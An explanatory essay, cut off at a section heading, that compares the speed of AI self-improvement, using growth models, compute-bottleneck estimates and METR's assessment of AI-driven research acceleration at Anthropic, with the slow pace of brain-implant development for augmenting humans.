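# Whether AI can improve itself faster than it can improve augmented humans

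## The two kinds of improvement being compared

A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. People with paralysis already use experimental ones to move a cursor or type. Some technologists expect advanced AI to design interfaces good enough to join a human brain to an AI system, and they hope this will keep people relevant as machines surpass them. But the same AI could also improve its own software, which may be much faster. The value of the plan therefore depends on how fast AI can improve augmented humans compared with how fast it can improve itself.

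The best-known advocate is Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. According to Teslarati, a news site that follows Musk's companies, he contrasts typing, at about 10 bits per second, with a computer's speed of a trillion bits per second. He thinks a much faster link could create a symbiosis of human and machine intelligence, and might solve the "control problem" of keeping powerful AI under human direction. Olson (2026), in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, says Musk wants to let humans keep pace with superintelligent systems that could go wrong.

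Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want AI development halted, think augmentation cannot let humans keep pace with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call augmentation far more constrained than AI as a way to produce greater intelligence. An augmented human (a person who can think better because of technology) still has a biological brain, with fixed signal speeds, inside a skull that can be opened only by surgery.

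### One round of improvement in AI

AI gets better when companies use more chips or find better software for the chips they have. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses "software" to mean nearly everything apart from the hardware: the structure of a model, the algorithm that trains it, the training data, and the "scaffolding", which is code around a model that lets it use tools or work alongside other copies of itself. Forethought cites an OpenAI estimate that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019 because of software improvements.

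To test a new way of choosing training text, for example, a researcher writes the code, trains one small model with the change and another without it, and compares the two. If the gain holds up at several model sizes, the change goes into the next big training run. That run produces a new model, which is a large file of numbers. The company copies the file to its machines, and every copy it runs from then on has the improvement. Some changes don't need a training run, because better prompts or scaffolding can get more out of an existing model.

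Once AI systems also do the researcher's work, from choosing the question to refining the result, each improved model can do the research that produces the next one, which creates a feedback loop. When this happens on a fixed stock of chips, it is called software-only self-improvement. Forethought expects that soon after AI can do all of this work, companies could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers today.

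A fixed supply of chips would slow the loop by limiting how many experiments can run at once, and so would training each new generation of model, which can take months. Forethought thinks both limits might ease with time, since more efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments and training runs need. The limits would still matter, though, because even a million AI researchers would have to wait for the same chips.

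Companies have so far automated part of this loop. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

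### What a brain interface does

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A recording electrode gets information out of the brain by picking up the spikes of nearby neurons. A stimulating electrode puts information in by passing a small current into the tissue, which makes nearby neurons fire. Too much current damages the tissue. A device may record, stimulate, or do both.

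In its 2021 guidance on implanted interfaces for people with paralysis or amputation, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the parts these systems usually have besides electrodes. Hardware and software process the signals, and an "effector", such as a computer, a wheelchair or a prosthetic limb, carries out the command. Some systems also have a stimulator, and sensors that send a sense of touch back to the user.

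The software that turns spikes into commands is the decoder, and a person has to help set it up. In a typical calibration session the user watches a cursor travel to a series of targets and tries to move it there. Meanwhile the system counts the spikes at each electrode in every short slice of time. It now has many pairs of spike counts and intended movements, and it fits a formula that gets from the one to the other. The simplest formula is

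v = Wx + b

where x is the list of spike counts, v is the speed and direction of the cursor, W is a table of weights (how much each electrode counts towards each direction) and b is a constant correction. After calibration the decoder applies the formula to fresh signals many times a second. Newer decoders often use a neural network in place of the formula, but they learn from the same sort of pairs. Nothing here amounts to reading thoughts in general. The decoder has learned how spikes at certain electrodes go with certain intended movements, and that is all it knows.

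Neuralink's device is of this kind. Its electrodes sit on fine, flexible threads in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, and connect to an implant set in the skull. The system gives the user another way to work a computer, but as Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, it does not cure paralysis or restore movement, sensation or natural speech.

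Today's brain interfaces restore lost functions rather than raise intelligence. The FDA's guidance defines the devices it covers by that purpose, and the agency's *Neurological Devices* page describes the wider field in similar terms: treating disorders, helping to restore hearing and sight, and adding function after the loss of a limb. Moving a cursor by thought is a huge gain for someone who cannot use their hands, but a person who can use a mouse already has that ability.

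Enhancing brain function is much harder than restoring it. Yudkowsky and Soares note that screens already deliver information from the internet to the brain. To beat reading, an implant would have to connect new knowledge to the beliefs and skills a person already has, and scientists are far from knowing how the brain stores those. More electrodes would help gather the data needed to find out, but they would not be enough on their own.

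### One round of improvement in a person

Suppose engineers want an implant with twice as many electrodes. They design it, build it, and test it on the bench for faults in parts such as the wiring, battery and insulation. They then test it in animals. The FDA generally recommends animal tests for new designs, significant changes to old ones and new medical uses, and in most cases it wants the tests done on the finished device. For an implant meant to last, researchers should record from the animal at intervals over the life of the implant, then examine the surrounding tissue for damage. A small feasibility study in people may follow, and then a larger pivotal trial, whose results the company uses to seek permission to sell the device.

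Each human participant needs an operation. In January 2024 a surgeon in Phoenix removed a circular piece of Noland Arbaugh's skull so that a robot could sew Neuralink's threads into his motor cortex. Vance observes in *The Merge* that Arbaugh, as the company's first patient, received the worst implant Neuralink would ever make. Later patients can get a better one, but earlier patients need another operation to get new electrodes, so nobody can give a thousand people an improved implant overnight.

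Neuralink took about eight years to get from its founding to Arbaugh's operation, and about 34 more months to get the FDA's permission for what it calls the first US pivotal trial of an implantable brain interface. By the time permission came in November 2026, more than 30 people had taken part in its studies. Forethought estimated in 2025 that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months. At that pace, it would double between five and six times in 34 months, a roughly 50-fold gain. The two figures don't measure the same thing, since a doubling in efficiency is not a doubling in intelligence, and Neuralink was also improving its device during those months. Still, the 50-fold figure describes a period when humans were doing most of the AI research.

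A device for raising intelligence would probably be harder to test and get approved than Neuralink's. The FDA's guidance covers only devices that restore movement or sensation, and it mentions cognitive assessment as a case where animal studies may be unsuitable. Tests in monkeys can show whether an implant is safe and whether its signal lasts, but not whether it would make a mathematician better at mathematics. Developers would need human volunteers for that, most likely healthy ones, who would take on the risks of brain surgery without having a disability to treat. The guidance is not binding, and regulators could relax their rules in an emergency, but it would be harder to speed up healing or to find out sooner whether an implant still works after three years.

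One part of the device does improve at the speed of software. The decoder is a program, and a company can replace it without touching the electrodes. The same is true of any AI system connected to the device. Advocates can fairly say that a "merged human", a person whose brain is closely coupled to an AI, would benefit from AI's progress without new surgery. But a better decoder cannot recover signals that the electrodes never picked up, and any step that has to pass through the brain still takes about as long as it did before. The AI could avoid that delay by dropping those steps and working alone.

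### Takeoff, parity and relevance

"Takeoff" here means the period from when AI can do AI research without people to when it is far better than the best humans at almost everything. Authors use different start and end points, so their figures are hard to compare unless those points are clear.

The length of takeoff matters because brain interfaces need time to arrive. The augmentation lead time is the time between the start of AI-led work on a cognition-raising interface and its use by enough people to matter. As an illustration, if the lead time is five years and the work begins on the first day of a two-year takeoff, the interface arrives three years after takeoff ends. If takeoff lasts ten years, people have the interface for the second half of it. An earlier start or a shorter lead time would also help the interface arrive in time.

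What the devices must achieve depends on whether the goal is parity or relevance. Parity means that augmented humans match the best AI at intellectual work. Relevance means that their work or decisions still affect outcomes, whether or not they match the AI.

Parity is much the harder of the two, because augmented humans would have to keep improving as fast as AI for as long as AI went on improving. Suppose the two start equal on some common scale of ability, and AI doubles every year while augmented humans double every five years. After five years AI has grown 32-fold and the humans twofold, so AI is 16 times ahead. After ten years it is 256 times ahead. No such scale exists, and the rates may not stay constant, but any lasting difference in growth rates compounds in this way.

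Augmented humans could stay relevant without matching AI's abilities. An augmented scientist might find a flaw in a safety method that everyone else had missed, or understand an AI system's plan well enough to refuse it. People can also matter because of their authority, as the people at OpenAI who decide whether to pause a system don't need to code better than it does. But that authority may not mean much for long if they can no longer follow what they are approving, and augmentation might help them keep up.

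Musk's phrase "keeping pace" is a claim about parity, so the objection applies to it directly. Yudkowsky and Soares reject parity outright, yet on the same page they favour augmenting humans, because smarter people might help humanity find a way out of the danger. Musk and these critics are closer on relevance than they sound, and for relevance the timing matters more than the final gap between AI and augmented humans.

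### The kinds of evidence

Nobody has observed an AI takeoff or made a person more intelligent with a brain implant, so estimates of both rates of improvement have to rely on indirect evidence.

Economists and forecasters study AI improvement with growth models, equations that link research effort to better software. A central quantity is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time cumulative research effort doubles. In the simplest models, where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. The weak point of this approach is that the estimates of r come from years when humans did the research.

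Measurements inside AI companies are more direct. OpenAI's follow-up *Research acceleration* report, of November 2026, tracks how much its researchers use AI agents, how they spend their time, and how much code and how many experiments they produce. One result, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), is that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. Such results show which parts of the loop AI can already do, but they are weaker evidence of how fast the whole loop runs. OpenAI itself expected in September that overall progress would lag behind such measures.

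On the human side, physiology sets limits that no company or regulator can change, such as how fast nerve signals travel and how much information a person can take in or give out per second. A brain coupled to an AI may get around some of these limits. Clinical trials show what human engineers have achieved for patients with paralysis under present rules, including when they achieved it and what failed. These results are only a starting point for guessing what AI-led work could do for healthy people.

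Estimates of how far AI could shorten that work come from experts, and they are informed opinions about something that has not happened. Whether augmented humans would matter during a takeoff depends on who would make the decisions and whether involving a somewhat smarter human would change them. These questions require strategic argument because measurements of bandwidth or software efficiency can't answer them.

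## Growth models: how fast AI software could improve itself

Growth models of AI research include two opposing effects. Better software provides more research labour, which speeds up progress. But researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last.

In 2025, the research group Forethought published two detailed attempts to model how fast AI software could improve itself. In March, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether this self-improvement would keep speeding up on a fixed stock of chips, which they call a software intelligence explosion. In August, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, estimated how fast and how far it would go. Both papers start at the beginning of takeoff.

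### A toy version of the loop

Forethought's March paper explains the idea with a toy example. Suppose a company's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the doubling after that takes 18, the four researchers then running need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer because the number of papers required triples while the number of researchers only doubles, so progress "fizzles".

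Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. The two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months. That is impossible in reality, so some limit that the toy example leaves out would eventually have to slow progress.

Progress speeds up if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the last, or equivalently, if r, the returns to research, is above 1. In the fizzling example r is about 0.6, and in the accelerating one it is about 1.7.

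### The equation

The August model adds chips. Let S be the level of AI software, L the amount of research labour and C the computing power available for experiments. Labour and chips combine into research input, R:

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much labour counts compared with chips. Software then improves at the speed

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

where a is a constant. The exponent λ allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". When λ is 0.6, doubling the research input raises the speed by only about half. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

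Because AI does all the research, L rises in proportion to S. The stock of chips stays the same, so C is a constant. Putting both facts into the formula gives

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λα − β)

In the exponent, λα is the help that better software gives to research, and β is the growing difficulty of that research. Progress speeds up when r = λα/β is above 1. If research needed no chips, α would be 1 and r would be λ/β.

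So each doubling takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.6, the value Forethought uses, and chips left out for now, an r of 1.5 gives β = 0.4, and each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would then take a little under eight times as long as the first. If r is 0.8, β is 0.75, and each doubling takes about 1.11 times as long as the last.

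Forethought's median value for α is 0.5, which makes the change from one doubling to the next more gradual. For the same two values of r, the ratios become 0.93 and 1.05. The table uses these ratios, keeps r fixed throughout, and starts with a doubling of about 11 days, which is Forethought's median estimate for the start of takeoff.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
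|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.93 | 2.8 months | 4.2 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 3.8 months | 7.5 months |
| 0.8 | 1.05 | 4.8 months | 12.8 months |

In the long run, the loop fizzles if r is below 1, but over the first ten doublings, whether r is above or below 1 changes the time taken by only two months. A loop that will eventually fizzle can still move very fast for a year, and that first year may matter most to people waiting for a brain interface. In a similar example in the March paper, with a slower start, the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7. Forethought calculates that software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year.

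### Estimating r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The best data come from image recognition. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and got a central estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought also lists Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software, which run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic puzzles.

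These figures need adjusting before they can describe a takeoff. They cover efficiency but not new abilities, and they come from years when the supply of chips was growing. In the March paper, Forethought guessed that r was between 1 and 4 under those conditions and would be about 0.5 to 2 with chips held fixed. For the August paper, Forethought went through the adjustments one at a time:

| Adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
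|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of training image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't pick off the easy gains that come with each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software improves | 1.2 |

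Some of these adjustments are based on data. The first doubles r because small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying it by 1.7, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. The adjustment for hardware scale uses an OpenAI estimate that efficiency at a fixed level of performance doubled every 16 months, where Epoch had found nine. Other adjustments are closer to guesses, and they strongly affect the result. Without the one for fine-tuning and scaffolding, r would be about 0.8 and the loop would fizzle out. Forethought allows for this uncertainty with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so the evidence doesn't show whether r is above or below 1.

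### From r to years of progress

The August model needs two more main parameters to turn r into a forecast. One is the initial speed-up, or how much faster software improves once AI takes over the research. Forethought imagines replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That is 900 times as much labour, but the speed-up would be much smaller because the chips stay the same and many of the researchers would duplicate each other's work. Five AI researchers surveyed estimated an overall speed-up of 2 to 20 times, which Forethought converts to an average of about 10 times for software alone. A simple economic calculation gives 15. Forethought chose a cautious median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32.

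The other parameter is the distance to the ceiling, the point where no further software improvement is possible on the same chips. By one estimate, a person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 arithmetic operations. Forethought assumes that training the first AI able to automate AI research will take about 10^28, so matching the efficiency of human learning would be a 10,000-fold gain, or four orders of magnitude. Forethought widens this estimate to a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

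AI could then learn more efficiently than people do. It could train on better data, and on far more of it than anyone meets in a lifetime. It also would not be limited by the brain's slow signals or by learning rules that change each connection using only nearby information. Forethought guesses that removing such physical constraints, which an augmented human would still face, would bring a 3- to 100-fold gain. With these and other gains, Forethought puts the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point. In the model, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the ceiling.

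Forethought then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each parameter from its range, calculates how software would progress, and repeats this many times. The results are the share of runs in which each outcome occurs. A "year of progress" is the progress made in an average recent year, from both chips and software. Three such years separated GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, from the first ChatGPT.

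| Progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Forethought holds the stock of chips constant, which probably makes these figures too low, since companies would keep buying chips. It also assumes that nobody pauses to check that the AI is safe or to understand what it has done. Any such pause would slow progress.

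Most of the speed comes from the initial jump. With every parameter at its median, the formula gives a first year with about four years of progress at the recent pace. During that year r drops below 1 after roughly 15 doublings, and at its fastest the software improves only about 1.3 times as quickly as it did on the first day. An initial speed-up of 2 instead of 8 would give about one year of progress, and a speed-up of 32 would give about six. For the first year of takeoff, the size of the initial jump matters at least as much as whether r is above 1, which the debate has concentrated on.

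### Whether chips would hold the loop back

Since chips limit how many experiments can run at once, adding AI researchers might do little to speed up progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, sets out this objection in economists' terms. A more general formula for the pace of research is

Y = [½C^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

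where ρ measures how well labour and chips can replace each other. If ρ is below zero, extra labour on its own can raise the pace only up to a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ) times the starting pace. Epoch AI has pointed to data from American manufacturing that imply a ρ of −0.4. At that value, even an unlimited supply of perfect AI researchers would make software improve less than six times as fast as it does today. At −0.2 the limit is 32 times. The August model has no such limit, because its way of combining labour and chips is the special case where ρ is zero.

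Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide to AI research. In the manufacturing data, the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while in a takeoff it would change by several orders of magnitude. Factory workers in these studies become more numerous but not smarter or faster. AI researchers can also change how they work, for example by running smaller experiments, stopping failures early, or looking for gains in scaffolding that need little computing power. Davidson guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. Within that range, the bottleneck makes little difference until AI labour is about 100,000 times the human contribution.

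Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments, and that these take less compute as software becomes more efficient. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are close in size to the biggest training runs, and so grow along with the models. He replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips for ten years, so the number of such experiments has fallen, yet software has kept improving quickly. That is a fair point, but the number of AI researchers rose steeply over the same period, which may have hidden a slowdown.

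Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from AI companies to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips. An elasticity above 1 means that the two can largely replace each other, while one below 1 means that research needs both and a shortage of either holds it up. If chips can easily replace researchers, a company should buy many more chips per researcher when chips get cheaper relative to salaries. To test this, they collected data on wages, chip prices, staff numbers and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

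Their basic model gave an estimate of 2.58, which means the loop could run away with a fixed number of chips. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate dropped to about zero. In that case, the loop could run away only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, which they consider fairly implausible.

The data can't show which of the two models is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, though that number was one of the two things they were trying to compare. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

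Davidson defines a software explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it) in under a year without new chips, and puts the chance of one at 10 to 40% after accounting for bottlenecks. The chip bottleneck does little to support the case for merging, though. If a lack of experiments holds back AI research, it should hold back implant research more, because implant experiments are harder to speed up.

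### Training time and work that can't be shared out

The largest training runs take months. At Forethought's median starting pace, software efficiency would double about eight times during a three-month run, and the new model would be out of date before it was finished. Forethought replies that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to finish sooner. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could cut the run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model.

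In the August paper, Forethought tested this by adding retraining to the simulation. As a rough median, an accelerating loop needs five doublings of software before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining it needs six, because one doubling is used to shorten training runs. The results hardly changed, and the chance of three years of progress in one year stayed at about 57%. But this test covers only changes in pace after takeoff begins. The initial jump comes from the separate estimates described above, which Forethought relies on to allow for training time. If the people surveyed gave training time too little thought, progress in the first months would be slower than in the model.

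Even with shorter training runs, some research would still have to happen in order. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that builds robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds. Similarly, an AI experiment often depends on the result of an earlier one, and a million AI researchers must avoid repeating each other's work.

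The models described so far use λ to make each extra researcher less useful, but with enough researchers the pace can still rise without limit. Trammell argues that only a limited number of researchers can usefully work together at any moment, and that raising this maximum takes research of its own. If the maximum rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly, the explosion is delayed, and if it rises too slowly, there is a one-time gain in speed but no explosion. So r above 1 would no longer be enough for an explosion, although r below 1 would still rule one out.

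Nobody knows how fast the maximum would rise. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results without years of training. Each copy can also become more intelligent, which helps regardless of how many there are. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time to find the size at which adding agents stops helping.

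### When ideas get harder to find

The models already account for the common objection that AI research will run out of easy ideas. The parameter β measures this effect, and an estimate of r shows whether past progress was fast enough to make up for it. However, the standard models assume that enough weak researchers can do the work of a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that under this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

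Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. An explosion needs both to improve. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost at once and then waits for humans to do the rest. If only capability improves, the AI workforce doesn't grow, and the same chips have to be spread over more tasks.

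Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. Tadepalli measures capability by the length of task AI can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and a little under half of the growth came from software. This gives an estimate for r of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while the research workforce has grown about 2.4-fold, which gives an estimate of only 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52.

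Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulated runs. He warns against reading this as a probability because the inputs are too noisy. He also leaves out computing power for experiments. His model always leaves some tasks to humans, so it describes the period leading up to takeoff better than takeoff itself.

The largest uncertainty is how fast efficiency has improved. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose study Tadepalli uses, retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes that help more at larger scales of computing. If only that factor counted once the supply of chips stopped growing, r would be about 0.1 and the loop would fizzle immediately. That estimate is probably too low, because companies already have enough chips to benefit from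 the other changes. But the study suggests that much of what looks like progress in software came from growth in computing power.

Slow automation of the remaining tasks could also hold back the loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also models the rest of the economy, where extra output can pay for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. In a summary for World Commerce Review, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the same economists explain that their simple case assumes there are no bottlenecks from tasks that only humans can do. They think such bottlenecks are important, but that AI could overcome them by taking on new tasks fast enough.

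### How far to trust the numbers

Equations and simulations can make a paper look better founded than it is. Forethought guesses, for instance, that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm would be worth a factor of 3 to 30, but gives no reason why the factor couldn't be 300, or 3 million. The "about 60%" could easily be mistaken for something closer to a measurement, but it is the share of simulated runs that reached three years of progress in one year, using ranges that the researchers chose. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill think the whole debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise.

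Forethought calls its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, tells readers not to trust the exact figures, and provides an online tool for trying others. The core of the simulation is only four lines long, so there are few places where an error could go unnoticed. Anyone who instead guesses how fast AI will improve is still making assumptions about the same quantities, but leaving them unstated.

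Some of the guesses also matter more than others. A higher ceiling would mainly make the most extreme outcomes more likely, because three years of progress is about three orders of magnitude, and even Forethought's lowest ceiling is six away. The initial speed-up affects every result, and it is the parameter AI companies can begin to check, by measuring how much faster their research goes as AI does more of it.

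## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Forethought had to guess how much faster AI research would go once AI took it over. There are now some measurements of how much AI speeds it up while people are still in charge. The most thorough are in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models.

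### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

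The data included benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try those models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on "well-specified" tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have clear instructions and gradable results. The team was very unsure of the figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

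### The capability index

The public part of the evidence is a capability index called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI. An index is useful because any one benchmark stops telling models apart once they all get nearly everything right. Epoch's index puts many benchmarks on a single scale by assuming that

share of answers correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half the answers right. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests.

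METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. For unreleased models it could use the date on which most Anthropic employees got access. In the main analysis, scores rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate, or roughly two years of progress at the old pace in one year. The result depends a good deal on which models and assumptions go into the calculation:

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
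|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | about 1.7 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make 1.9 look too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

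If the baseline period before late 2025 was slow for Anthropic, a return to normal would also look like acceleration. However, the newest internal models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at public models could still have argued for a single jump caused by the release of Claude Mythos.

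No index can show why the models improved faster. METR could compare progress before and after, but it couldn't compare Anthropic's progress with what the company would have achieved in the same year without AI.

### How much of it is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that guess and the 1.9 figure are both right, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its old level, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Anthropic staff disagreed about how much was due to AI.

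Readers can't check the 80% because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to list what was missing, including estimates of progress in algorithms, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to protect information that could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that they made the work harder to check. Readers also can't check METR's finding that there was no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which Lorica (2026) considers important in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

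Anthropic had made its own estimate in August. Brinsa reports that the company publicly described the gain in research speed as significant but less than a doubling. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of just below a 2-times speedup, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

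Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic said in a filing to investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by July.

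Anthropic has reason to make its progress look fast to attract investors, but also to report slightly less than 2, because that is its safety threshold. Having an outside team with access to internal data partly addresses both problems, which makes the assessment better evidence than anything Anthropic could publish alone.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

Some reported figures are much higher than two. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In informal polls on the company's chat system in October, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

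People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. When METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools in May, the median answers were a threefold gain in speed and a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. METR suspected that these figures were too high. In the same month, METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used as evidence that its models were not yet automating research. It found the survey weak because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options.

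A controlled trial that randomly chooses which tasks developers must do without AI would be better. But developers have started leaving tasks they don't want to do without AI out of these trials. One told METR (2026) that working without AI was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If developers leave out the tasks where AI helps most, the trial will understate how much it helps.

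Even an accurate measure of researchers' speed would not measure progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speed-up of labour as one where the company would do equally well if it lost all its AI tools but its staff got four hours of work done in every hour, including meetings and thinking. In April, the essay's author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached a factor of four by that definition.

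Cotra works backwards from a doubling of overall progress to the speed-up in labour that would explain it. If software used to supply half to two thirds of progress, and the contribution from chips grows no faster than before, software must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She uses the same kind of formula as Forethought, with equal weight on labour and experiments, so she squares the software speed-up to get the labour speed-up. Allowing for some uncertainty in the first step, she gets a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times.

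Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. That is close to the 12 in the staff polls, though both numbers are rough and the agreement may be luck. Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from the eightfold rise in code and found a labour speed-up of more than 2 in every model he tried. He had to assume that each line of code was as good as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling.

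If Cotra's arithmetic is roughly right, a large gain in researchers' speed produces a much smaller gain in progress, because the chips they use don't get any faster.

### Which research tasks agents finish at OpenAI

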